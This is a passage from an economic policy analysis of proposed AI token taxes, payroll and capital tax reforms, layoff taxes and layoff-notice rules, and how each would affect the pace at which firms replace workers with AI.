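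The bill treats open-weight models differently, because anyone can download and run them without buying tokens from the developer. A company that deploys such a model would pay the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Suppose two firms use AI to help their staff write letters. The one that buys access from an AI company would probably pay more because of the tax, while the one that runs an open-weight model would owe no tax.

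All the tax revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would award grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. At the starting rate, every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion in tax. If a job with the required health insurance and paid leave cost $75,000 a year, $3 billion would pay for 40,000 jobs for a year.

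Casar wants to make large AI companies pay for these jobs and to remove incentives to automate. These aims partly conflict, because the tax discourages automation only if AI companies pass it on to the firms that use their products.

The House referred the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means (U.S. Congress, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna joined as a cosponsor two weeks later, and PRIA lists no roll call votes. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

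#### Rates that rise with unemployment

The bill ties its rates to U-4, a measure of unemployment slightly broader than the official one. U-4 adds people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none is available to them. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes U-4.
2. If U-4 is 5.0% or lower, the rates stay at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue.
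3. If U-4 is higher, formulas in the bill raise both percentages.
4. The company applies the resulting rates and pays the larger of the two amounts for the year.

Unemployment responds late to the kind of damage AI seems to be doing. A firm that stops hiring graduates adds to unemployment only if those graduates look for work and find none. This may be why the gap in the payroll data has not appeared in graduate unemployment. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so if U-4 stood at 4.5%, roughly 850,000 more people would have to be out of work before the tax rates rose.

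If a tax on AI use took effect after layoffs, many firms would already have paid to integrate the AI product and reorganized their work around it. They could not recover that money by going back to human workers. A tax high enough to prevent a layoff might therefore be too low to reverse it.

Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. The US rate peaked at 10% in October 2009, four months after the recession ended, and stayed above 5% until 2015. A rule like the one in H.R. 10044 would have kept the tax above its starting rate for about seven years because of a financial crisis. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a shock like the 2020 pandemic but probably not a slow recovery. In a boom, people who lose work to AI may find other jobs quickly, so the tax would stay low even though AI was displacing workers.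 That error would do less harm because those people would need less help.

The trigger makes more sense as a way to fund jobs. A person who loses work in an ordinary recession needs a job as much as one who loses it to AI, and rising tax rates would bring in more money when more people needed help. Casar's argument that a tax on AI ties "the solution to the problem" is also about funding, since revenue would grow with AI use.

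According to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), one of Senator Brian Schatz's planned bills would use a different trigger, starting a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Waiting two quarters would filter out brief jumps in unemployment, but if AI prices halve every year, they would fall another 29% in that time.

### How little delay a low rate buys

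If prices halve every year and AI companies pass on the whole tax, the delay formula, ln(1 + t)/g, gives about 10 days for a 2% tax and about 16 days for a 3% tax. If the companies absorb half of the 3% tax, the delay is about 8 days.

| Tax rate | Price halves every two years | Price halves every year | Price falls 200-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 3% | 31 days | 16 days | 2 days |
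| 10% | 100 days | 50 days | 7 days |
| 100% | 2 years | 1 year | 48 days |

The last column uses the recent fall in token prices reported by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The cost of a whole task may fall more slowly, because newer models often use many more tokens per task.

The higher rates in H.R. 10044 would still delay adoption only briefly unless they rose steeply. If high unemployment raised the rate from 3% to 30%, the tax would delay adoption by about four and a half months, assuming prices halve every year. A six-month delay would need a rate of 41%.

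These delays apply only where a firm is waiting for AI to become cheap enough, and for many tasks it already is. If a task costs $30 by hand and $1 in tokens, ignoring integration and supervision, a 2% tax lowers the firm's saving from $29 to $28.98, and a 100% tax lowers it to $28. The worker becomes cheaper only if the tax exceeds 2,900%. If integration and supervision cost $20 per task, the firm saves $9 without the tax, and the rate would have to exceed 900%.

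In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the corrective tax is 30% of the wage, which would be about $9 on this task. H.R. 10044 would charge 3 cents at its starting rate. The gap is large because the corrective tax is based on what the worker earned, while H.R. 10044 taxes spending on tokens, which is small and shrinking.

Taxing AI at the same percentage as workers would not replace the lost payroll tax. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, describes the price of a token as the wage of machine labor, which would suggest taxing tokens at the payroll tax rate of 15.3%. Suppose $1 of tokens replaces work that cost an employer $30, including the employer's share of payroll tax. The token tax would raise about 15 cents, while the full payroll tax on that work was about $4.26. A token tax would have to be about 426% to collect as much. The government needs to make up this loss only if the worker doesn't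 find another job.

These taxes could still be a useful source of revenue, because a 3% tax changes few decisions. Some people in the industry have accepted the idea as a way to raise money. In a 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a levy of about 3% of AI revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax.

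Leddy cites Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who warn that a specific tax on AI "would likely do far less than its supporters hope." They expect it to slow adoption without raising enough money to address the national debt. At the rates in H.R. 10044, it would not slow adoption much either. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax is for. The rates support this criticism, because a legislature that wanted to delay replacement by a year would start from something like 100%, a rate that a legislature seeking revenue would avoid.

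### A fixed charge per token

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed taxing commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. Because the tax would be charged per token, it would not shrink as AI prices fall. At 50 cents, it would add 5% to the price of a model priced at $10 per million tokens and double the price of one priced at 50 cents.

The AI Daily Brief objects that a fixed tax would become confiscatory as prices fall. But because the tax would not fall with prices, it would have a lasting effect on the pace of replacement. Cuban's rate is too low for that effect to matter in most office work. If the $30 task uses 100,000 tokens, the tax is 5 cents. Even if the tokens became free, the firm would pay the 5 cents to avoid spending $30.

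The charge would also shrink as models became more efficient. If a model did the task with 20,000 tokens, the tax would be one cent. A government would have to charge $90 per million tokens, nine times their price, to impose the $9 corrective tax on 100,000 tokens. This would make AI too expensive for many uses that replace no workers, such as checking a student's essay or searching old medical records.

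The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, raises a related objection in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*: a tax on AI's inputs applies equally whether the AI replaces workers or assists them. A nurse who uses AI to write up notes may consume as many tokens as a system that replaces a clerk. If the tax leads the hospital to drop the nurse's tool, it slows the spread of AI without preserving a job.

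A charge on each task that moves from a person to a machine would target the replacement of workers more directly than a token tax. But a tax authority would have to determine which tasks had moved, whereas it could assess a token tax from billing records alone. Tokens are not a uniform unit either, since developers divide text differently. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single token.

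### Training credits and foreign data centers

Because AI's effects are uncertain, Rajan proposes starting with a low tax and letting firms claim credits against it for training workers. A low rate would give the tax authority time to set up billing and auditing before much money was at stake. It would also limit the damage if AI turned out mainly to assist workers.

The credit could cancel the tax's small effect on the pace of automation. Suppose a firm that buys $10 million of AI a year owes 3%, or $300,000, and can deduct every dollar it spends on training workers from that amount. If it already spends $400,000 on training, it owes nothing, and would still owe nothing if it used AI for one more task. The credit would also reward training that the firm would have provided anyway. Limiting it to additional training would reduce that problem, but a firm that did enough additional training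 would still pay no tax on further automation. H.R. 10044 taxes AI companies, so a credit for employers would need a different design, such as a tax on the firms that buy AI.

Others object that taxes on computing would move the industry abroad. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation analyzed proposals to end a tax break for data centers and expects companies would respond by building more of them in other countries. The foundation would rather tax AI's profits than the equipment. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also warns that blocking data centers would send jobs and tax revenue overseas, although he wants to abolish their subsidies.

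These arguments concern data centers and do not apply in the same way to a tax on use. If the United States taxed computing done within its borders, an American insurer could avoid the tax by using a model that runs in Canada. If the tax were based on the customer's location instead, it would apply wherever the data center was.

Papernotes' *Token Taxes* summarizes a case for a token tax that centers on where the tax is collected. Countries would collect it where people use the tokens, as they do with value-added tax. Corporate taxes mostly benefit the countries where AI companies are based, and taxes on computing benefit those with data centers. A country with neither could still tax the AI that its firms used in place of local workers.

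The proposal also addresses cheating by providers, who could underreport tokens that customers never see, such as those a model generates while working through a problem before answering. Auditors would start with inexpensive checks from outside the model and move in stages to inspecting the system itself. But the system may be in another country, where the auditors have no right to inspect it. A small country could threaten to block a provider that refused inspection, but a block would cut off the country's own firms.

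### Taxing consumers instead of businesses

In *The future of tax policy* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend taxing tokens sold to consumers but exempting sales to businesses. A household that subscribed to a chatbot would pay the tax, while an insurer that used the same model to process claims would not. This tax would not slow the replacement of workers, because t would be zero in the insurer's adoption condition.

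The exemption follows from the production efficiency theorem. A tax on business inputs can also build up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer sells access to a model for $1, and a software company uses it in a service that it sells for $3. If both owe 3% of revenue, they pay 12 cents in total. A single company that did both jobs would pay only 9 cents. The tax would encourage companies to merge, or to do more of the work themselves, just to avoid it.

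Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They would instead tax what people finally consume, including AI services, and leave firms free to choose how to produce it. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the work.)

They also approve of taxes on services that machines provide to consumers, such as robotic delivery. These taxes may distort production, however. Suppose a person can deliver a parcel for $10 and a robot can do it for $9.50. A 10% tax on robotic delivery alone raises its price to $10.45, so customers choose the person even though human delivery costs 50 cents more to provide. A tax on the robot itself would distort the choice in the same way. Only an equal tax on both kinds of delivery would avoid this distortion, and it would not slow replacement.

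#### How the advice changes as labor income shrinks

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, set out two stages. In the first, AI displaces much human labor, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. About three quarters of US federal revenue now comes from taxing labor, and this source would shrink. In their model, the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a share of the economy's output, is

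s/(1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people change their working hours when their take-home pay changes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when labor receives two thirds of income. It falls to 33% when labor receives 40%, and to less than 10% when labor receives a tenth. Output might grow so much that the revenue still rose in dollars, but it would be a smaller part of the economy.

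Consumption taxes would then have to raise most of the money. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all current US taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. If evasion or other practical problems limited such a tax, they would accept some tax on ordinary returns on capital as second best.

In the second stage, AI systems run much of the economy themselves and use a growing part of its output to build more data centers and power plants. Little of that spending passes through human consumption, so a consumption tax would miss it. Taxes on computing and robots would then become appropriate, though there would be little human labor left for them to protect. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax on the capital of such systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4%. That tax would determine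 how much of AI's output people consume and how much the systems reinvest.

Korinek and Lockwood treat taxes as a source of revenue, so they mostly set aside the case for using them to slow the replacement of workers. But they discuss research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that a government may want to discourage technologies that replace labor if it is costly to help the losers through taxes and transfers. A tax on robots would encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead, and Korinek and Lockwood say similar reasoning applies to taxes on tokens and computing.

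A token tax is less able to steer the development of AI once human labor has lost most of its value, so a tax meant to do this would have to start early, while employers still had good reasons to pay for human work. It would also have to distinguish between uses of AI. A uniform 3% charge raises the price of a tool that helps a nurse and one that replaces a clerk by the same percentage, so it gives developers little reason to prefer the first.

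## Changing the taxes on employing people and buying machines

A government can slow the replacement of workers without taxing AI, by removing advantages that machines already have in the tax code. These advantages may be large in the United States. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that moving to the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4%. Other economists doubt the estimate, and the US factories that gained most from a tax break for equipment hired more people.

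### Effective tax rates on workers and machines

An effective tax rate is the share of the return to labor or capital that all taxes together take. For labor, Acemoglu and colleagues compare what an employer spends on a worker with what that spending is worth to the worker. They count a 15.3% payroll tax, an income tax of about 10%, and a loss on employer-paid benefits, which workers value at about 65 cents per dollar. This gives an effective tax rate on labor of 25.5%, or 33.5% if the calculation includes the government support that people lose when they find work.

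The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's required pre-tax return that goes to tax. If a machine must earn 5% a year for investors to receive 4%, the rate is 20%. The rate depends heavily on how quickly the firm can deduct the machine's price from its taxable profit. Normally the firm spreads the deduction over several years, which makes the tax saving less valuable. Bonus depreciation, which the United States has used almost continuously since 2001, lets firms deduct part of the price at once, and full expensing lets them deduct all of it.

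With a 21% profit tax, a firm that deducts the full price of a $1,000 machine in the year it buys it, which is called full expensing, saves $210 in tax that year. In effect, the government pays 21% of the price and later takes 21% of the income. A machine that just breaks even before the profit tax therefore also breaks even after it. Shareholders still owe tax on dividends and capital gains, but pension funds and other untaxed investors hold many of the shares. A firm that borrows can also deduct the interest, which can push the effective tax rate below zero. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective rate on equipment and software, averaged over types of firm and finance, was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after Congress introduced full expensing in 2017.

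*How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reports that full expensing began to phase out in 2023 and that Congress restored it permanently in 2025, but still gives 5% as the current rate. Tax analyst Adam Michel notes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that firms can now also deduct the cost of research and factory buildings immediately. They must still spread the cost of most other buildings over three to four decades.

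A firm that subscribes to an AI product deducts the fee as an ordinary cost, just as it deducts wages, so expensing does not directly affect it. Expensing does make servers cheaper for data center owners. Suppose that without it, owners had to deduct a server's price in five equal yearly installments, starting at once. With a 21% profit tax and a 7% discount rate, the server would have to earn about 3.3% more to break even. Even if servers were the entire cost of an AI product, and its price halved every year, ending expensing would delay replacement by only 17 days.

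### Why an automation tax is second best

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues ranks tasks by how well people do them compared with machines. Firms use machines up to the task at which both cost the same, and people for the rest. The government needs a fixed amount of revenue and chooses the taxes that leave households best off.

It should tax labor or capital less if taxing it would cause people to supply much less of it. The supply elasticity ε measures this response, as the percentage by which supply rises when the share of the return that people keep after tax rises by 1%. The best tax rates τ satisfy

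capital: τ/(1 − τ) = v/ε

labor: τ/(1 − τ) = v/ε − f

where v reflects how badly the government needs revenue and f corrects for a shortage of jobs. Evidence that people who lose a job earn about 15% less in the long run suggests that such a shortage exists, since a job is then worth more to a worker than the alternative. The calibration uses elasticities of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, and its results imply that v is about 0.236 and f about 0.115. The capital formula then gives 0.363, or a tax of 26.7%, and the labor formula gives 0.223, or a tax of 18.2%. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from f.

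| Policy | Labor tax | Capital tax | Automation tax | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – |
| Best mix | 18.2% | 26.7% | None | +4.0% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.2% | +1.1% |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.4% | 12.9% | +1.6% |
| Automation tax and lower labor tax | 24.9% | 10% | 13.1% | +2.0% |

Under the production efficiency theorem, the best mix of taxes includes no automation tax, because once the other taxes are right, firms' costs reflect what labor and machines are worth to society. An automation tax helps only if a legislature cannot or will not correct the other taxes. Suppose a worker costs $20 per insurance claim and a machine costs $19.90. Keeping the worker wastes 10 cents per claim. But if she would otherwise not work, replacing her costs the government about $5 per claim in lost taxes,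 and she loses a job that is worth more to her than her free time.

This reasoning applies only to tasks that machines do barely more cheaply than people. Where machines are much better, Acemoglu and colleagues would leave them untaxed or even subsidize them, because cheap machine work can raise demand for the human tasks that go with it. Their automation tax is narrower than a tax on all robots or all tokens. In a comment published with the paper, the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz doubts that tax authorities could tell which investments affect which tasks. He thinks wage subsidies for workers at risk of displacement would be more practical.

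The best mix of taxes raises welfare by only 0.38%, measured in consumption, because some of the extra output compensates people for working more. The automation tax alone raises welfare by 0.09%.

### Disputes about the tax advantage

The case for this reform's high capital tax depends on people continuing to save and invest when the government takes more of the return. In another comment published with the paper, Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago cited research that puts the supply elasticity of capital between 6 and 14, well above the 0.65 that Acemoglu and colleagues used. Robert Hall of Stanford suggested that if capital supply were infinitely elastic, the best capital tax would be about 10%, roughly the actual rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the evidence does not support an infinite elasticity, and Restrepo added that employment would still rise with elasticities higher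 than theirs. If capital markets work as imperfectly as labor markets, the reform's gains are about half as large.

Michel argues that the 5% rate is low largely because the calculation mishandles the timing of deductions. Zwick raised a more specific concern, that Acemoglu and colleagues could be underestimating the corporate tax rate because they estimate it from actual tax payments, which fall when firms take deductions early and recover later. But in their formulas, a higher corporate rate doesn't change the tax on fully expensed equipment that corporations finance with shares, and it lowers the tax on equipment they finance with debt. Correcting the corporate rate upward would therefore not raise the 5% figure.

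Other estimates show a much smaller gap. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* cites Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's finding that the United States taxed labor only slightly more than capital in 2018. Michel cites average effective tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s. But average rates include the tax on unusually high profits, which a firm does not expect from one more machine that barely pays for itself. A low rate like the one Acemoglu and colleagues calculate is therefore more relevant to the firm's decision whether to buy that machine.

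The critics' best point is that the main tax difference between employing a worker and buying a machine is the employer's 7.65% payroll tax. As Watson and Michel note, firms can deduct both wages and the cost of machines immediately. The 25.5% rate on labor also includes income tax, which raises an employer's costs only if the employer has to offer higher pay to attract workers. The 20-point gap between the tax rates on labor and capital may justify changing the overall mix of taxes, but it does not measure how much tax an insurer saves by replacing a clerk with AI.

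The trend may also be specific to the United States. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, found that tax rates on labor and capital had stayed roughly constant over the previous decade in most of the European countries they studied. They calculated these rates by dividing tax revenue by the income it came from, so the rates are not directly comparable with the American ones. Stable rates can still favor capital, but they make it harder to blame recent tax changes for automation in Europe.

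### When cheaper equipment creates jobs

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the factories that gained most from bonus depreciation cut jobs, as they should have if tax breaks for machines mainly helped firms replace people. It used confidential Census data on US manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. Bonus depreciation is worth most to plants that would otherwise have to spread their deductions over many years. The normal schedules depend largely on a plant's industry, so two plants can own similar machines but benefit differently. The study compared the third of plants that stood to gain most with the rest, before and after the policy began.

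By 2011, capital at the favored plants had grown by 7.8% relative to the others, employment by 9.5%, and the number of production workers by 11.5%. Productivity did not improve. Average earnings fell by 2.7%, which the researchers attribute to changes in the workforce, including more young and less educated workers.

A tax break on machines makes them cheaper relative to workers, which encourages a plant to replace workers. It also lowers the plant's costs, so the plant can sell more and needs more machines and workers. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90% of the increase in production jobs to this growth in output. They also estimate that machines and production workers complement each other, so a plant that buys more equipment needs more people to run it.

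The growth is surprisingly large for such a small subsidy. Bonus depreciation lowered the cost of an investment by about 2.5% on average. If capital makes up a fifth of a plant's costs, that reduced its total costs by only 0.5%. Yet the estimates imply that plants expanded by 10%. Curtis and colleagues suggest that the early tax savings also gave plants cash that they would have had trouble borrowing. The study measures only the difference between plants, so some of the added jobs may have come at the expense of industries that benefited less.

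These results are more consistent with the model of Acemoglu and colleagues than they seem. In that model, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s also raised employment, by 1%. The argument against the cuts is that they cost $162,851 in lost revenue per job, whereas a labor tax cut with the same total cost would have created jobs for $45,954 each.

The kind of equipment matters too. Bonus depreciation covers trucks and barges as well as robots, and Curtis and colleagues cite research showing that robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in the period they studied. The tax break is the same for a truck that needs a driver as for one that drives itself. Most of the equipment that factories bought in the 2000s probably needed operators, so the study provides little evidence about machines whose main purpose is to replace them.

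Research on office technology could be more relevant to AI. Zwick mentions a study by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang in which state tax breaks led firms to buy more equipment, including computers. Those firms employed more skilled workers but fewer unskilled ones. Katz points to evidence from France that automation increased employment in industries with foreign competition but not in others. An insurer that serves only domestic customers may therefore have less room to expand than an exporting factory.

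Ending bonus depreciation for all equipment would be a poor way to protect office workers from AI because it would barely raise the price of an AI subscription and might reduce factory employment. South Korea's 2018 cut to a tax credit had a narrower target.

### What payroll tax cuts do to hiring

A payroll tax cut lowers W, the cost of a worker in the adoption condition, unless wages rise to offset it. Economists have traditionally expected wages to rise this way because employers compete for a nearly fixed supply of workers. Michel relies on this view when he argues that the employer's payroll tax does not penalize hiring.

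Sweden provides evidence against it. Employers there paid a payroll tax of more than 31%, with no upper limit on taxable earnings. To reduce youth unemployment, the government cut the rate to 21.3% in July 2007 for workers turning 19 to 25 that year. In 2009 it cut the rate to 15.5% and included those turning 26. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) used records covering the whole population to compare workers just below the age limit with slightly older ones. The cut reached nearly every eligible worker because the government's payroll software applied it automatically.

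Eligible workers' wages did not rise relative to older workers' wages, so employing a young person became about 12% cheaper. Youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms with many young employees also grew faster than firms with a moderate number, and they raised pay for all their staff, including those too old for the tax cut. Saez and colleagues interpret these raises as firms sharing the savings, perhaps because paying young workers more than their colleagues would have seemed unfair. Comparing wages only by age would have missed these raises, which offset much of the fall in labor costs at those firms.

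In 2003, Finland began an experiment that cut employers' payroll taxes by 3 to 6 percentage points in parts of the north and east. Ossi Korkeamäki and Roope Uusitalo compared firms there with similar firms elsewhere. They found that faster wage growth in the target region offset about half of the tax saving, and they found no significant effect on employment. In Chile, where payroll taxes fell much more in the 1980s, Jonathan Gruber found that wages rose enough to offset the entire saving.

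The Finnish cut was smaller than the Swedish one and applied to workers of all ages, so employers could raise everyone's pay without treating colleagues differently. This may partly explain why the two cuts had different results. It also suggests that a general payroll tax cut would lower the cost of labor less than a cut for one age group.

A payroll tax cut for young workers would target the group in which the US employment gap is concentrated, but it might do little about reduced hiring, the gap's main cause. An earlier version of *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* reported that youth employment in Sweden rose after such a cut mainly because fewer young people left or lost their jobs, not because firms hired more. The gains were also larger where youth unemployment had been high, so a similar cut might do less where young people find work easily.

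### The delay and its cost

Removing the 7.65% employer payroll tax would delay replacement by ln(1.0765)/ln 2 = 0.106 years, or about 39 days. This assumes that the AI product's price halves every year, integration costs nothing and wages do not rise. If half the cut went to higher wages, as in Finland, the delay would be about 19 days. Larger tax cuts would delay replacement somewhat longer.

| Change in labor taxes | Delay if wages do not rise |
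|---|---|
| Remove the 7.65% US employer payroll tax | 39 days |
| Cut the effective labor tax from 25.5% to 18.2% | 49 days |
| Cut payroll tax from 31.4% to 15.5%, as in Sweden | 68 days |

Integration costs lengthen the delay. For the $20 insurance claim with $8 in integration and supervision costs, removing the employer payroll tax cuts the cost of the worker by about $1.42 and delays replacement by 66 days.

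The second row of the table corresponds to the labor tax in Acemoglu and colleagues' best tax mix. Their 4% employment gain compares two long-run situations with the same technology. If AI keeps getting cheaper, firms would soon automate as many tasks under the new taxes as they would have under the old ones, though lower labor taxes could still encourage people to work.

The tax cut would lose a lot of revenue because it would cover all employees, whether or not AI threatens their jobs. Federal payroll taxes raised about $1.7 trillion in fiscal 2024, and employers paid nearly half, so removing their share would cost roughly $800 billion a year. A tax on AI could not easily replace this money. Michel cites an optimistic scenario in which annual spending on AI is $1.4 trillion. Even if the tax did not reduce that spending, a government would have to take 57% of it to raise $800 billion.

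Limiting the cut to young workers reduces the total cost but not necessarily the cost per job. If a cut like Sweden's raised the share of young people working from 60% to 62.5%, one in 25 young workers would have a job because of it. For each of these jobs, the government would give up 15.9% of pay on all 25 workers, or about four times a young worker's annual pay. Taxes on the new jobs and lower spending on unemployment benefits would offset part of this cost.

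### Credits for new hires

A hiring credit costs less than a subsidy for all workers because the government does not pay for people who already have jobs. During the 2009 recession, France gave firms with fewer than ten employees a credit for hiring low-paid workers. Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that it raised employment without raising wages. They say it worked largely because it was unexpected, temporary and aimed at jobs whose wages could not easily adjust. In their simulations, a permanent credit cost much more per job.

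AI makes those conditions hard to meet. Replacement could continue for many years, and employers would come to expect a temporary credit that the government kept renewing. Employers might also postpone hiring if they expected a credit.

A government also has to decide which hires qualify for the credit. Rewarding only growth in a firm's total workforce misses many firms that are automating. An insurer that plans to cut its staff from 100 clerks to 90 would get nothing for keeping 95 if the credit starts at 101. A credit for every new hire would reach this insurer, but it would also pay for ordinary turnover, and a firm could dismiss people and hire others to collect it.

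### Taxing layoffs

A layoff tax makes it more expensive to end a job. The United States already has a weak version in its unemployment insurance system, which states finance mainly through a tax on employers. An employer's rate rises when its former workers draw more benefits, a practice called experience rating.

Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole argued in 2008 that firms should, as a starting point, pay the whole cost of the benefits their layoffs cause. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year, and not working is worth $20,000 to her because she can use the time for other things. If she loses her job, unemployment insurance pays her the other $30,000, so she is no worse off. Without a layoff tax, the firm dismisses her once her work is worth less than $50,000, but society loses unless her work is worth less than $20,000. If a layoff tax makes the firm pay the $30,000 benefit, it dismisses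 her only when her work is worth less than $20,000. The government also no longer needs a payroll tax to finance the benefit.

Blanchard and Tirole would set a lower layoff tax where firms have too little cash to pay it. (Mandatory severance pay changes the firm's decision in a similar way, but the money goes directly to the worker.)

In this example the firm decides once. When AI gets cheaper every year, the firm can also choose when to dismiss the worker, and the tax has less effect. If the firm waits a year, it saves interest on the tax, and it owes nothing if the worker quits in the meantime. With 5% interest and a 15% chance that she quits, postponing a $30,000 tax is worth $6,000 a year, so the firm waits until AI saves it $6,000 a year. If she costs $50,000 a year, integration is free and the AI product's price halves every year, the tax delays her dismissal by 67 days, even though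 it equals 60% of her annual cost.

Actual unemployment insurance taxes are far lower. Florida, for example, taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, at a maximum rate of 5.4%, or $378 per worker. Suppose a firm there replaces 900 of its 1,000 employees with AI. It would then pay at most $37,800 a year in tax for the 100 who remain. If the dismissed workers draw $3,000 each in benefits, the state pays out $2.7 million. A firm that automates most of its work avoids most of the tax, because the higher rate applies to a much smaller payroll.

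Firms respond to these incentives. Robert Topel estimated in 1983 that more than a quarter of US unemployment from temporary layoffs arose because employers did not pay the full cost of unemployment benefits. But temporary layoffs are easier to avoid than permanent ones, since the firm wants the workers back.

Like the layoff charge on robots, a general layoff tax would miss firms that automate by leaving vacancies unfilled. It would protect existing staff, but it could discourage hiring and so make it harder for applicants to find work. If an employer sees a 50% chance of dismissing a new recruit within two years, a $30,000 layoff tax adds about $15,000 to the expected cost of hiring her.

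Contractors create another gap, because a firm can end a contract without a layoff. If the tax applied only to employees, firms would have a reason to use contractors for any work they expected to automate. A government could tax the end of long contracts too, but it would have to distinguish a supplier that lost a customer from a worker who lost a job.

New firms might not pay the tax. A startup could sell insurance with 20 employees and an AI product that handles claims. If it took customers from an insurer with 1,000 clerks, the insurer would have to dismiss some clerks and pay the tax, even though the startup automated the work. The government could exempt layoffs that result from lost sales, but then an insurer that replaced its own clerks with AI would try to blame its competitors.

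## Requiring notice, disclosure or consultation before layoffs

Many governments regulate how employers carry out layoffs. An employer may have to warn workers in advance, state whether AI caused the layoff, or negotiate with workers' representatives first. Advance warning helps workers move to better jobs, according to research from Sweden, but it does little to slow the adoption of AI. Requirements to disclose AI's role have so far produced almost no information, and requirements to negotiate matter mainly where they make layoffs more expensive.

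### Notice under the WARN Act

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires 60 days' written notice of large layoffs. It covers layoffs of at least 50 people at one location by employers with at least 100 employees, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). Part-time and recently hired workers do not count toward these numbers. Unless the employer is closing a site or a whole unit, the layoff must also include at least a third of the site's workforce or at least 500 people.

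Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees at one site uses AI to replace 300 clerks in several departments. Federal law requires no notice, because 300 is less than a third of the workforce. The insurer would have to notify all the clerks if they made up a claims department that it shut down. Employers can also avoid giving notice by spreading layoffs out. Smaller layoffs at a site generally count together under the act only if they occur within 90 days, so an employer that dismisses 40 people every four months never reaches the threshold.

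An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. It also risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government, though it can avoid the penalty by paying the workers within three weeks. Workers have to sue to get their money, because the Department of Labor does not enforce the act.

The act allows shorter notice after a natural disaster, when the employer could not reasonably have foreseen the circumstances behind the layoff, or when it was trying to raise money to keep a site open and notice would have ruined its chances. A planned switch to AI fits none of these exceptions. An insurer that suddenly lost a major customer to an automated competitor might qualify for the exception for unforeseeable circumstances.

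Several states go further.

| Law | Employers covered | Layoffs covered | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 100 or more employees | 50 at one site, if they are a third of its workforce | 60 days |
| California | 75 or more employees at the site | 50 within 30 days | 60 days |
| New York | 50 or more full-time employees in the state | 25, if they are a third of the site's workforce | 90 days |
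| New Jersey | 100 or more employees | 50 in the state | 90 days |

California's version would cover the insurer's 300 clerks wherever in the building they worked. Since 2023, New Jersey has also required employers to pay severance of one week's pay for each year of service, even if they give full notice. Employers that don't give full notice must pay four more weeks' pay.

Compliance with the federal act has been poor. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that the act covered about a quarter of the large layoffs and closures in 2001, and that employers gave notice in only about 36% of those cases. Fewer than one in ten of that year's large layoffs and closures therefore came with a required notice. John Addison and McKinley Blackburn compared displaced workers' accounts from before and after the act took effect and found that it had done little to increase notice.

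### Stating that AI was the cause

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers about automation when they file a layoff notice. The form has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year and that none ticked the box. Still none had done so by December 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

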